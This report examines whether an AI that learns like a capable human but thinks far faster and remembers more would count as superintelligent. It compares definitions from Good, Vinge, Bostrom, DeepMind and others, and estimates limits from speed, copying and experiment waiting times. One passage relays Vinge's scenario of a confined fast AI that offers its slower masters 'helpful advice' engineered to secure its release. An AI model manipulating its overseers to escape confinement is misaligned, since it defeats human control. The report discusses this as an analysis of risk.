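# Whether human-level skill acquisition plus superhuman speed and memory would amount to superintelligence

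## The question and the notions it uses

Superintelligence most commonly means an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. This definition, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, does not specify how a machine would get so far ahead. The machine might have to think better than any person, drawing conclusions from evidence that the cleverest human could not. Or it might learn and reason about as well as a capable person, and be ahead only because it works much faster and remembers much more. AI researchers disagree about whether the second kind of machine would count as superintelligent.

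In this report, "the combined system" means a machine that combines human-level skill acquisition with superhuman speed and memory. Suppose a gifted student needs 5,000 hours of study and practice to become competent in contract law, which is about two and a half years of full-time work. The machine also needs 5,000 hours' worth of study and practice, with the same cases and exercises and as many examples to grasp each idea. But it runs a thousand times faster, so it finishes in five hours, and it forgets nothing afterwards. At that rate, running day and night, it would learn about 1,750 fields in a year. This assumes that all the practice can happen at the machine's pace, which is a large assumption.

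Whether human-level skill acquisition combined with superhuman speed and memory would amount to superintelligence matters for both forecasts and tests. Computers already have the speed and memory, so if human-level learning is the only missing part, superintelligence should arrive at almost the same time as the first machine that learns as well as a person. Otherwise, forecasts need a separate, later date for superintelligence. Similarly, a test whose highest score represents human-level learning can detect superintelligence only if such learning on a fast computer is enough for superintelligence.

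In March 2026 the AI researcher François Chollet argued, in posts quoted by the blog Noahpinion, that intelligence has an upper bound. The blog's author, Noah Smith, has claimed in an essay republished by Asia Times that superintelligence is already here. In October, Nathan Lambert's *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026) predicted that models would become superhuman engineers within a few years without becoming "dramatically different in nature".

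### Skill, and learning a skill

A chess engine beats every human at chess but will never learn anything else. It has great *skill*, which is how well a system performs a given task, however it came to do so. It has no *skill acquisition*, which is becoming competent at a task one was not prepared for. In people the two usually go together, since anyone who plays superb chess must have learned it. Machines can have skill without skill acquisition. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series*, an overview of the learning tests that grew out of Chollet's work, explains that developers with unlimited training data can "buy" skill. If a company trains a system on a hundred million chess positions, its high score reflects those positions and is little evidence of how it would cope with a newly invented game.

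In an article by The Decoder, Chollet compares skill to travelling on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones to places nobody has reached. In ordinary usage, too, people tend to call a child gifted for learning fast rather than for knowing a lot, and *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) uses this to argue for equating intelligence with learning efficiency. Chollet has a formal measure along these lines, but the informal idea is enough to state the question.

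The hypothetical fixes the combined system's skill acquisition at the human level but leaves its level of skill open. Someone who practised law for four thousand years without ageing or forgetting might learn no faster at the end than at the beginning. They would presumably still be a better lawyer than anyone who has ever lived, though people disagree about how much better.

*Sample efficiency* is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. A learner can have poor sample efficiency and still learn quickly in calendar time, as OpenAI Five, a system OpenAI built to play the video game Dota 2, did. According to *Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'* (2022), Five needed 45,000 years of game time, whereas human professionals spend less than ten years on the game. A large computer cluster can run that much play in a reasonable amount of calendar time. Five beat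 human players at first, but a few days later, after some practice, the humans could beat it. The combined system would have the same access to practice as Five but would need only the few years that a professional needs. At a thousand times human speed, five years of Dota would take less than two days.

One can also count experience in single moves. ARC-AGI-3, a test launched by ARC Prize in 2026, puts the player into unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, and the score depends on how many actions the player needs to work out the rules and win. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported that two leading models scored below 1%. By September, in the more favourable of two test set-ups, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on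 ARC-AGI-3*.

Human-level sample efficiency is no longer purely hypothetical, at least in small games with fixed rules and definite goals. However, the count of samples starts when the game begins, so it excludes Astra's training data. Games also differ from fields such as law and chemistry. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Gary Marcus (2026) called the system impressive but still expected "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks".

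### General and narrow ability

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI roughly as capable as a person across most cognitive tasks, but sources differ on the exact definition. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), defines it as a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. ARC Prize defines it as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A system that combined human-level skill acquisition with superhuman speed and memory would meet ARC Prize's definition before it had studied anything. It would not meet DeepMind's until it had learned enough of the tasks, which at these speeds might take an afternoon or a month.

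People use the term "AGI" loosely in public debate. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. Neither man specified a definition or a test, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out, and no generally accepted test exists. Under ARC Prize's definition, the combined system is an AGI on a fast computer with a large memory, and the question is whether it needs anything more to be a superintelligence.

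Computers have long been superhuman at particular tasks. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) uses the word "savant" for a system that greatly exceeds people in only one or a few domains, such as a pocket calculator or a program that predicts how proteins fold. Genewein and colleagues also exclude such systems from superintelligence, including the Go-playing program AlphaGo. Speed and memory are therefore not sufficient by themselves. A calculator is fast and a database retains everything stored in it, but neither can learn a new occupation. If the combined system is different, it is because human-level learning lets it apply its speed and memory to any subject.

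### Two kinds of memory

*Working memory* is what a mind can hold and relate at one moment, and *long-term memory* is the stored knowledge and experience it can recall later. Having more of one does not bring more of the other. A lawyer with a vast long-term memory could have read every judgment and be able to recite the relevant one, but would need a vast working memory to keep all four hundred pages of a contract in mind at once and notice that clause 9 defeats clause 212.

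*A Definition of AGI* (2025) divides general intelligence into ten components, with long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, and speed listed separately. Storage includes verbatim recall, which can work without understanding the meaning, but also the ability to link previously unrelated pieces of information, which sounds much like learning. Depending on how broadly "memory" is defined, improving a system's memory may therefore also make it a better learner.

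### What the hypothetical leaves open

The meaning of "human level" depends on which humans are used for comparison. Genewein and colleagues raise this problem ("compared to which humans?") before they settle on the median. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) argues that people differ so much at any given kind of cognitive work that there is no human level, and that it is better to distinguish systems that match a typical professional from systems that match an expert. The choice of comparison can change a system's score even if the system stays the same. ARC Prize first measured players of ARC-AGI-3 against the second-best human on each level. Its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* announced a switch to the median human, because a single unusually efficient run, possibly a lucky one, could set the earlier baseline.

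The median person is a low standard for the combined system's ability to learn, and it is doubtful that a system at that level would ever master research mathematics, however long it studied. The best human ever in each field is the highest standard. Nobody has been the best learner in every field, so a machine that met this standard would already learn better than any actual person. The gifted student falls between the two.

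The speed factor could be ten, a thousand or a million, which would cut the student's 5,000 hours to three weeks, five hours or 18 seconds. How much the factor matters depends on the bar for superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues set a very high one, on which a superintelligence should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years, and should need perhaps a tenth of the time. Even ten thousand experts put in 100,000 person-years over a decade. A single machine doing that much thinking in one year would need a speed factor of around 100,000, or somewhat over 20,000 if the experts work ordinary hours and the machine never rests.

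Superhuman speed could mean that only the agent runs faster, or that its surroundings do too. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) contains a thought experiment in which both speed up together, which changes only the pace of their interaction. If only the agent speeds up, it can think more between observations, and its decisions should improve. The combined system speeds up alone, so five hours are enough for the student's reading but not for a field trial of a new crop.

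A designer might enlarge only a machine's long-term memory. The machine would then know everything it had read, but its working memory would still limit it to reasoning over a handful of items at a time, as people do. Genewein and colleagues expect digital systems to have much more long-term and working memory than people. They add that today's systems have already memorised large parts of the internet.

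The remaining choice is whether the system can be copied. The owner of a digital system can duplicate its memories along with its program, so five hours of legal study by one machine could yield a thousand trained lawyers a moment later. Human memories can't be duplicated this way. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) argues that nobody can easily combine the abilities of different humans in one mind, while for AI this is possible at least in theory. With copying, the combined system resembles a large staff with identical training more than a single fast scholar.

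### The argument

The case for calling the combined system a superintelligence has four steps:

1. The combined system can learn any skill a human can learn.
2. Speed and memory turn this into performance far above the best humans in nearly every domain.
3. Such performance is what superintelligence means.
4. So the combined system is a superintelligence.

Marketing AI Institute relays a shorter version of the argument from an interview with Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. In this version, a mind that can learn to do every job is already a superintelligence, because once at work it keeps learning and eventually surpasses people. This leaves out speed and memory, which the four-step version uses to explain how a learner no better than a person could get ahead of the best people in every job. Without them, it is less clear why that would happen.

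The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject one of them. One premise, that the combined system can learn any skill a human can, looks true almost by definition, but *Human ≠ AGI* observes that an individual human can learn only a small subset of domains. If that is because life is short, speed removes the obstacle. If it is because few people have the aptitude for both topology and stage comedy, a faster copy of one person will reach the same limits sooner.

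The argument depends mostly on the claim that speed and memory lift performance far above the best humans. This requires a large amount of ordinary thinking to add up to results that no ordinary thinker gets. That is easy to believe for Dota, because practice games are easy to run in large numbers and each one ends in a clear win or loss. It is harder to be sure about theoretical physics. A thousand years of study by a merely capable physicist might produce the next general relativity, or it might only produce extensive knowledge of existing physics.

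Whether such performance counts as superintelligence depends partly on how the word is defined. Bostrom's general definition mentions only how well an intellect performs, but he also distinguishes forms of superintelligence. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) cites his description of one form, which has the same abilities as a human mind but works much faster. The combined system meets that standard almost trivially, even if it never does anything a person could not do with enough time. Someone who reserves the word for better thinking will not call the system superintelligent, no matter how many fields it masters in a year.

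## What the main definitions of superintelligence require

The oldest definition in regular use comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The combined system would have to far surpass humans at every intellectual activity, including learning something new from a handful of examples. The hypothetical fixes that ability at the human level, so on this reading the system fails, however well it does at the rest. But Good's wording also allows learning to be measured in hours instead of examples. By that measure the system far surpasses humans at learning, since it gets through the gifted student's 5,000 hours of law study in five hours.

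Good inferred from his definition that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, since designing machines is an intellectual activity, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The combined system might start the same process without meeting the definition. If people designed it and it can learn what they knew, it can repeat their work and continue it at a thousand times their speed, at least for the parts that consist of thinking. But Good did not believe that speed was all a machine needed. He thought people had the advantage in imagination, even though machines were faster and more accurate at routine calculation.

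### Speed as a lesser form

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge counted fast thinking as a form of superintelligence and called a mind that had it weakly superhuman. He was arguing that people could not lock up a superhuman machine and safely use its results. He imagined a prisoner in a house, with a thin data link to masters who think a million times more slowly, so that a year of the prisoner's thinking takes about half a minute of outside time. Over some years of thinking, he argued, the prisoner could no doubt come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to release. He expected such a mind to burn out within a few weeks of outside time, although at that speed a few weeks contain tens of thousands of years of thought.

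Vinge distinguished weak superhumanity, which is a human-equivalent mind run faster, from strong superhumanity, which would involve more than speed. He found it hard to say precisely what the strong kind would be like, but illustrated the difference with a dog's mind, which would remain a dog's mind even at very high speed. He thought that most speculation about superintelligence assumed the weak kind, and that thinking about the strong kind would produce better guesses. A system with human-level skill acquisition and superhuman speed and memory is weakly superhuman, though it remembers more than a human mind that has only been sped up. It is therefore a superintelligence in Vinge's terms, but of the kind he considered less important.

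Bostrom (1998), in *FAQ*, made the same distinction between "weak" and "strong" superintelligence. His example of the weak kind was an upload, a human brain copied onto a computer, running at a thousand times normal speed. Strong superintelligence would be qualitatively superior as well as faster. He added that the distinction might not be clear-cut. One reason to agree is that a chess player given a thousand times as long for each move will find combinations that look inspired, and an observer can't tell from the moves alone whether the player thinks better or just longer.

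A weak superintelligence may not meet the FAQ's main definition, which requires an intellect to greatly outperform the best human brains in practically every field. Suppose someone uploads a person with no talent for music and little for algebra, and runs the upload a thousand times faster. The upload is a weak superintelligence because it is a human-like brain at high speed, and the weak form has no requirement about how good the mind was to begin with. But it might never write a decent song or prove an interesting theorem, in which case it falls short of the best human brains in at least two fields and probably many more.

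### Bostrom's general definition and his three forms

*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) uses nearly the same general definition and lists scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among the fields it covers. The definition leaves open how the intellect works and whether it is conscious. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects and, although they can do things no individual can, they do much worse than one brain in many fields. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

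A single combined system has neither of these problems. It is one intellect, and it would be a formidable conversationalist, because a one-second pause gives it more than a quarter of an hour of thinking time to choose its words. It is less clear that it would be wise. People seem to acquire wisdom partly by living with the results of their decisions, and events such as a marriage or a war take just as long however fast the system thinks.

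It is less clear whether copies would meet the 1998 definition. A thousand copies of a trained lawyer closely resemble a law firm, which doesn't count as a superintelligence. However, Bostrom included groups when he distinguished three forms of superintelligence in his 2014 book. A commenter quotes his definitions under the LessWrong post *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence*. The speed form is ordinary human thinking done much faster. The combined system meets this form as soon as it is switched on, even without its superhuman memory. The collective form consists of many smaller intellects whose overall performance "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system". The quality form is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter".

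*Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, uses baking to illustrate the different kinds of improvement. A better baker might bake a cake faster, bake more cakes, or bake better cakes.

Whether copies of the combined system would form a collective superintelligence depends on what counts as a "current cognitive system". If the phrase covers only individual people, a few dozen copies might be enough. If it covers Google or the entire physics community, the copies would have to outperform groups of tens of thousands of people with different talents, even though every copy has the same talents and blind spots.

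The combined system seems unable to reach the quality form, since its ability to learn is assumed to be no better than a person's. However, the summary explains quality by comparing people with other animals, and people who have a particular cognitive capacity with people who lack it. A lawyer who can hold four hundred pages in mind at once has a capacity that no other lawyer has. If superhuman memory includes working memory on that scale, the system may be closer to the quality form than its description suggests.

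Bostrom counted speed as a form of superintelligence, but that does not mean he thought it was enough for most purposes. His short essay *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2009) called faster processing the most obvious advantage of machines, but suggested that better architectures and learning algorithms might be even more important than processing power and memory. His 2014 book of the same name argued that the three forms are equivalent "in a practically relevant sense", because each could eventually create the others. *Superintelligence 5* describes this as having the same "indirect reach", although the forms differ in "direct reach", meaning the tasks they are good at themselves. The combined system can become or build a quality superintelligence if people of ordinary ability, given enough time, could work out how to build a mind better than their own. Otherwise, the equivalence does not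 hold for this system, and it is limited to the speed form.

### What "greatly exceeds" compares

Suppose a barrister has one day to prepare a case. In the same day, the combined system does a thousand days' worth of preparation, or almost three years. By the next morning it has read every precedent and rehearsed every line of cross-examination, and it greatly exceeds the barrister by any ordinary standard. If the barrister also had three years, most of the gap would close, although the system would have forgotten nothing. If the case depends on a legal idea so original that no barrister of this ability would think of it in three years, the system probably won't think of it in a day either.

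The combined system is therefore far superior to humans at producing results by a deadline, slightly superior if both can think for as long as they need, and not superior in the kind of thought it is capable of. Bostrom's general definition is about performance, and most work has a deadline, including surgery, trading and military command. This favours the combined system in most paid fields. Scientific creativity, which he mentions by name, is an awkward case. General relativity would be no smaller an achievement if Einstein had needed twice as long, because people admire him for getting there at all.

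The definitions also differ in how many fields they require. The 1998 wording is "practically every field", the 2009 essay has "every significant cognitive domain", and one passage of the 2014 book has "many very general cognitive domains". A system with a gifted student's aptitudes plus superhuman speed and memory might be far ahead in law, medicine and engineering but merely good at pure mathematics. It could then meet the 2014 definition but not the 2009 one.

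### From individual experts to whole research fields

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale of five AGI levels instead of a single threshold. Genewein and colleagues say that "Competent AGI" on this scale corresponds to their own median-human standard, and that a system at the final level outperforms individual experts. The scale rates what a system can do, not how it learns, so a combined system with an empty memory would start at the bottom and climb as it studied, even though its ability to learn stayed the same. To reach the top, it would have to become better than the best specialist in almost every subject, which the argument's second step claims it can do.

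Genewein and colleagues set a much higher bar by comparing a superintelligence with large groups of people on virtually all tasks. They chose groups because one superintelligence might consist of millions of instances working in parallel, and they wanted to avoid having to say where an individual stops and a collective begins. Their hypothetical group has tens of thousands of experts, about as many as an entire specialised research field or a large corporation, and ten years to work on one problem.

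They also restrict the group to the technology, textbooks and other cultural resources of 2010. Without this limit, the standard for human performance would rise over time, since better tools make people more capable. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and giving it the task. They think a group starting from 2010 could not do this in ten years.

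A footnote makes the test even harder by defining the group's result as the best that people drawn from the whole of humanity could achieve, "whether that is via the best individual or an optimally-sized group". The combined system therefore can't pass just by doing more work than ten thousand average researchers. If one brilliant member of the group would solve the problem alone, the system has to beat that person. A single machine running at a thousand times human speed would also do much less thinking in total than the group, so it would need copies. Enough copies could match the group's labour, but it would still be uncertain whether that kind of labour solves the problem.

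Genewein and colleagues at DeepMind consider an alternative definition, "human obsolescence", under which a system is a superintelligence if it does virtually as well alone as it does with a large group of people. One combined system running at a thousand times human speed would fail this test, because ten thousand experts would contribute more thinking than the machine does. With a hundred thousand copies of the system, the experts' extra hours would be negligible. But a single person with a talent the machine lacks could still improve the result, since copying a mind doesn't give it new talents. Obsolescence is therefore a good test for abilities that speed doesn't provide. Genewein and colleagues rejected it as their main definition, partly because it could set the bar much higher if people learn to amplify themselves with AI. They also thought it invites a misunderstanding, since even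 a system that needs no intellectual help needs people to direct it towards results they find worthwhile.

They also concede that a system that performed at the level of human experts across a broad set of tasks, and no higher, would "arguably also constitute a form of artificial superintelligence", somewhere between their AGI and their full superintelligence. This is sensible because no human is an expert in everything. The combined system could reach this level fairly soon. Even if becoming an expert takes four times the student's 5,000 hours, the system could add more than 400 fields a year, provided it has the aptitude and can get practice as fast as it can learn.

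The report's list of the advantages of digital minds fits the combined system well: faster input and output, faster internal processing, larger memory, the ability to move between computers, perfect copying, and the sharing of experience between copies. None of these is a better way of drawing conclusions from the same evidence. The list deliberately covers only advantages that grow with more computing power, so the report may well assume that better learning will come from elsewhere.

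Better learning does matter in the theory behind Genewein and colleagues' definition. They take their idea of intelligence from the Legg-Hutter score, which averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks and gives simpler tasks more weight. The score is based on steps of interaction rather than seconds, so a thousandfold increase in speed raises it only if the additional thinking leads to better choices at each step.

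### Adaptability instead of generality

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026) propose replacing the term AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). They define SAI as intelligence that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, and that can also fill gaps in what humans can do. They prefer a definition based on learning because it has an obvious measure, the speed of adaptation to new tasks, whereas a definition based on performance needs an ever-growing collection of tests.

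They argue in part that human intelligence isn't general. Evolution made people good at what mattered for survival, such as moving around and planning, and people mistake this range for generality because they can't perceive what lies outside it. Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever. Carlsen is far better than other people, but it is not particularly hard to write a program that beats him easily. They conclude that humans are bad at chess and that Carlsen is good only by human standards.

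Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, the brain is general in that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

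The combined system is more or less a human learner with the limits on time and memory relaxed. If Musk and Hassabis are right, it should be able to learn many things that people in practice can't. But even a millionfold increase in speed or memory is finite and hardly changes the fraction of all possible problems that a mind can handle, so the reply is right on that point. The point matters less than it seems to, because SAI is about important tasks, and these don't require a machine that can learn every computable function.

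The combined system adapts a thousand times faster than a human if speed is measured in hours, but it needs as many examples as an ordinary human. The requirement to fill gaps is harder to meet. A learner who is like a person will tend to have a person's gaps, and chess may be one of them. The combined system could write a chess engine almost at once and consult it for every move. People aren't called grandmasters for using an engine this way, but that distinction wouldn't matter to an employer who only wanted the moves.

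The table applies each definition to a combined system with a gifted student's ability to learn.

| Definition | Bar | Does the combined system meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Good, ultraintelligent machine | Far surpasses the cleverest person in all intellectual activities | No, if learning counts by examples; perhaps, if it counts by hours |
| Vinge, weak superhumanity | A human-equivalent mind at much higher speed | Yes |
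| Vinge, strong superhumanity | More than a faster human-equivalent mind | No |
| Bostrom, general definition | Much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field | Only if long study takes a capable learner past the best people |
| Bostrom, speed form | Everything a human intellect can do, much faster | Yes, immediately |
| Bostrom, collective form | Many intellects that together vastly outstrip any current cognitive system | Not alone; perhaps with many copies |
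| Bostrom, quality form | Vastly qualitatively smarter than a human mind | No, unless a huge working memory counts |
| Morris and colleagues, final level | Outperforms individual experts | Only if long study takes it past them |
| Genewein and colleagues, broad expert level | Matches experts across a broad set of tasks | Probably, after some months or years of study |
| Genewein and colleagues, full superintelligence | Beats tens of thousands of experts with ten years and 2010 technology, in a tenth of the time | Not alone; uncertain with copies |
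| Genewein and colleagues, human obsolescence | Does virtually as well without people as with them | No, as long as anyone has a useful talent it lacks |
| Goldfeder and colleagues, SAI | Learns to exceed humans at anything important, and fills human gaps | Very fast learner by the clock; doubtful on the gaps |

### The dispute over a "country of geniuses"

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gave the best-known description of something like the combined system in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He avoided the term AGI and wrote about "powerful AI", which he summarised as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". *The Adolescence of Technology* repeated the definition in 2026. Under this definition, the system is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can use a computer in every way a remote worker can, and can work on a task for days or weeks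 without supervision. Millions of copies run at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and they can work separately or together.

The geniuses are slower than the combined system in the student example, and each is considerably cleverer than the student, but the two cases are otherwise very similar. The country's advantage over humanity comes mainly from numbers and speed, and its individual members are at or somewhat above the top of the human range.

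*Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence* argues that someone who expects human-level skill acquisition with superhuman speed and memory, and not much more, doesn't believe in superintelligence. The post defines that belief as thinking that intelligence beyond the human level would bring large additional power to steer the world, and that building it is practical. In the discussion, its author adds that the achievements Dario Amodei expects from his country of geniuses "are not the things you get out of a superintelligence". The author thinks a superintelligence would produce things like advanced nanotechnology much sooner than human-style research could. Amodei's main prediction for biology is 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years.

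Several people disagreed. One replied that a country of geniuses is clearly a superintelligence, and that Amodei just expects it to solve problems more slowly than others expect. Another checked the definitions from Bostrom and Wiktionary ("intelligence surpassing the level of a human genius") and found that none of them mentioned impact. On this view, the title should have said that Amodei expects superintelligence to have less impact than the author does. The author conceded that the word was a sloppy label for a bundle of beliefs and offered to use a better one if someone suggested it.

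The critics are right about usage. A country in which every citizen is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, and works at ten times normal speed or more, easily meets Bostrom's general definition. But the post also concerns a substantive disagreement about whether minds much better than the geniuses would accomplish much more. In an interview quoted in the discussion, Amodei doubted that a "Machine God" would be much more effective than 100 million geniuses at some problems, such as those in biology. He granted that intelligence has a very high ceiling in chess and Go. In other fields, he said, researchers eventually have to run the experiment and get the drug through the regulator, and being cleverer shortens this only to a limited extent.

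One commenter answered that people differ greatly in ability even though all their brains weigh about three pounds and run on about 20 watts, so the point of diminishing returns is probably far above human ability. This is a fair argument that much better minds are possible, but a weaker one about what they would achieve, because the variation among people doesn't show how much progress in biology is limited by biologists' ability and how much by the time cells take to grow. The same commenter expected a superintelligence to need far fewer experiments than people do, but neither the commenter nor anyone on the other side gave an estimate.

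On Amodei's view, a combined system with good enough members and enough copies would deliver most of what a better thinker could, at least in fields like medicine, so its failure to meet the stricter definitions would matter little there in practice. If the post is right, the difference between fast geniuses and something vastly smarter is the most important fact about the next few decades.

### Where the disagreement is only about the word

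Two people can agree about everything the combined system will do and still disagree about whether to call it a superintelligence, because one follows Bostrom's speed form and the other prefers the DeepMind group's standard of a whole research field. Their dispute is verbal, and they could end it by using a different word for each definition. People can reasonably set the bar at one expert, ten thousand experts or any fast human mind, depending on their purpose. A labour economist may care most about when a machine matches experts in every occupation, while someone who worries about confinement has reason to start worrying once a system reaches Vinge's weak form.

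Other questions would remain even if everyone stopped using the word "superintelligence". After a thousand years' worth of study, could the system produce a theory that the best physicists of its time would not have found? Would adding a gifted human to the team still improve the work? Could the system figure out how to build a mind that thinks better than it does? People who disagree about these questions make different predictions, and no definition can settle which is right.

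The argument's third step is that superintelligence means performance far above the best humans in nearly every domain. Whether that is true depends on how the word is defined. It is true on Bostrom's general definition but false on the DeepMind definition, since a system could beat every individual and still lose to a large group. It is also false for anyone who reserves the word for a better kind of thinking. If superintelligence is defined by speed, the argument doesn't need this step, because the machine as described already meets the definition.

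That last option makes the argument's conclusion much weaker. A fast copy of a mediocre chemist is a speed superintelligence, but it doesn't follow that it will out-think the best chemists or bring about Good's intelligence explosion. Anyone who claims those consequences has to show that speed and memory enable an ordinary learner to surpass the best human minds.

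## How far speed and copying can replace better thinking

The second step of the argument is that speed and memory would raise an ordinary learner far above the best people in nearly every domain. Speed is easier to test than memory, because engineers can measure how fast machines run and game-playing programs show what a player gains from more thinking time.

### How much faster a machine would think

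The case for a huge speed advantage usually starts by comparing brain cells with computer chips. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints the version in Bostrom's 2014 book. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a modern microprocessor runs at about two billion cycles a second, ten million times faster. Nerve signals travel at 120 metres a second or less, while processors can exchange signals at the speed of light. Bostrom calculated that anything a brain does in under a second takes little more than a hundred successive operations. The brain relies on doing many things at once and is poorly suited to long chains of calculation.

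These ratios are a poor guide to how fast a machine thinks, because a chip does very little in one cycle. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* estimates the speed of a language model on the A100, an older Nvidia AI chip. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a typical large model needs about 200 successive matrix multiplications per token. Each multiplication takes about 100 microseconds if the chip is working efficiently, so a token takes 20 milliseconds, or about 28 million chip cycles, and the model writes 50 tokens a second. A commenter on the post equates this with roughly 20 words a second, against perhaps one word a second for a fast typist, which would make the machine 20 times faster.

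Much higher speeds may be possible. According to *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a chip that switches a billion times a second would be ten thousand times faster than a neuron that fires a hundred times a second, even if each neural pulse needed a thousand transistor operations to imitate. An engineer who commented on the A100 calculation thought that hardware with a separate circuit for every connection in the network could run about a million times faster than the brain, but would need thousands of times more silicon than existing systems. Another participant doubted this, since signals take time to cross so much silicon. There is also a trade-off between speed and quality, because a model with more layers tends to think better but takes longer over each token.

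The combined system's thousandfold speed is therefore a guess about future hardware. Extra copies are much easier to get, because the same chip can work on many other requests in the 20 milliseconds that one token takes.

### Serial and parallel work

A thousand copies can read a thousand court judgments in the time one copy needs to read one, because reading one judgment doesn't depend on having read another. Such work is *parallel*. A proof in which every step uses the one before it is *serial* work, and extra copies don't help with it. A faster machine finishes both kinds sooner, so one machine at a thousand times human speed is more useful than a thousand machines at human speed.

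Genewein and colleagues imagine millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today. They find it "hard to argue" that this would not be the step from AGI to superintelligence, even if each system stayed at human level. Their bar for superintelligence uses a group of 20,000 experts working for ten years, which amounts to 200,000 expert-years. One combined system running at a thousand times human speed supplies 1,000 expert-years in a year, so 200 copies could supply the same amount of work as the group in one year. If the experts keep ordinary working hours and the machines never stop, about 45 copies are enough.

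This assumes the work divides freely, which it rarely does. A simple way to allow for this is to raise the number of workers to a power below one. With an exponent of 0.5, for example, a team must be four times as large to get twice as much done.

Such a penalty reduces the experts' output more than the copies', because the experts depend more on numbers. The harder the work is to divide, the better a few fast machines do by comparison. With an exponent of 0.5, the 20,000 experts achieve only as much as 141 people would without the penalty, or about 1,400 expert-years over the decade. Two copies of the combined system achieve the same in one year. If the exponent is below about 0.46, a single copy can match the experts' decade of work in a year.

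Copies may also coordinate more efficiently than people do. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive could talk to every employee directly, which would remove the need for most layers of management. However, the calculation treats all workers as interchangeable, whereas in a real group of 20,000 experts, one person may know something the others have missed.

### Waiting for results

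Suppose a research project takes people ten years, eight spent thinking and two spent waiting for experiments to finish. At a thousand times human speed, the thinking would take about three days, but the experiments would still take two years, so the whole project would take just over two years. Even unlimited thinking speed could not make the project more than five times faster, an example of the limit computer scientists call Amdahl's law.

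The table shows how long a ten-year project would take at different speeds.

| Waiting as a share of the original project | At 10 times human speed | At 1,000 times | At 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 year | 4 days | 5 minutes |
| 1% | 1.1 years | 40 days | 37 days |
| 5% | 1.5 years | 6 months | 6 months |
| 20% | 2.8 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| 50% | 5.5 years | 5 years | 5 years |

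A system that has to finish in a tenth of the experts' time will therefore fail on any project where unavoidable waiting takes up more than about 10% of that time. Such projects include much of medicine and agriculture, though little of mathematics. Genewein and colleagues point out that AI research has the same problem, because even purely digital researchers have to wait for their experiments, which tend to get larger, and for factories to make better chips.

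Some of the waiting is avoidable. If the two years consist of 24 unrelated experiments that take a month each, a laboratory with enough equipment can run them all in the first month. This is harder if each result determines what to try next. If every experiment has two possible outcomes, the laboratory can run the first experiment, the two that might follow it, and the four that might follow those, all at the same time. It then advances three steps a month and finishes in eight months, but it runs 56 experiments instead of 24. The number of experiments grows quickly as the laboratory looks further ahead. To advance six steps a month, it would have to run 63 at a time.

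Good judgement also saves time. A chemist who can tell that an experiment will fail doesn't have to run it. Genewein and colleagues expect more capable systems to form better hypotheses and need fewer experiments. A system that is merely fast should get some of the same benefit, since it can do a thousand days' worth of thinking during each day it waits for a result. How much this helps depends on how much the extra thinking improves its choice of experiments.

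### How much ability extra thinking buys

Chess is convenient for measuring the value of extra thinking time because a program can play itself with different time limits. On the Elo scale used to rate chess players, a 100-point lead means an expected score of about 64%. In one set of matches, the program Komodo Dragon 2.5 gained 55 points when its time per move rose from one second to two. Further doublings added 47, 44 and 34 points. The full sixteenfold increase was worth 180 points, enough to score about 74% against the same program at one second per move. Another program, Stockfish 14, gained only 114 points over the same range.

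The gain from doubling speed used to be larger. In a computer-chess forum thread, *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo* (2026), one participant recalled that a doubling once added about 70 Elo points and said it adds almost none for today's best programs. Another participant disputed the latter figure. At a steady 70 points per doubling, a thousandfold speed-up (about ten doublings) would add 700 points, giving a program an expected score of 98% against itself at the original speed. At the rates for Komodo and Stockfish, the gain would be much smaller.

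The flattening may be due more to chess than to thinking in general. The best programs make so few mistakes that most of their games end in draws, so they have little room to improve. There is presumably much more room in physics and medicine.

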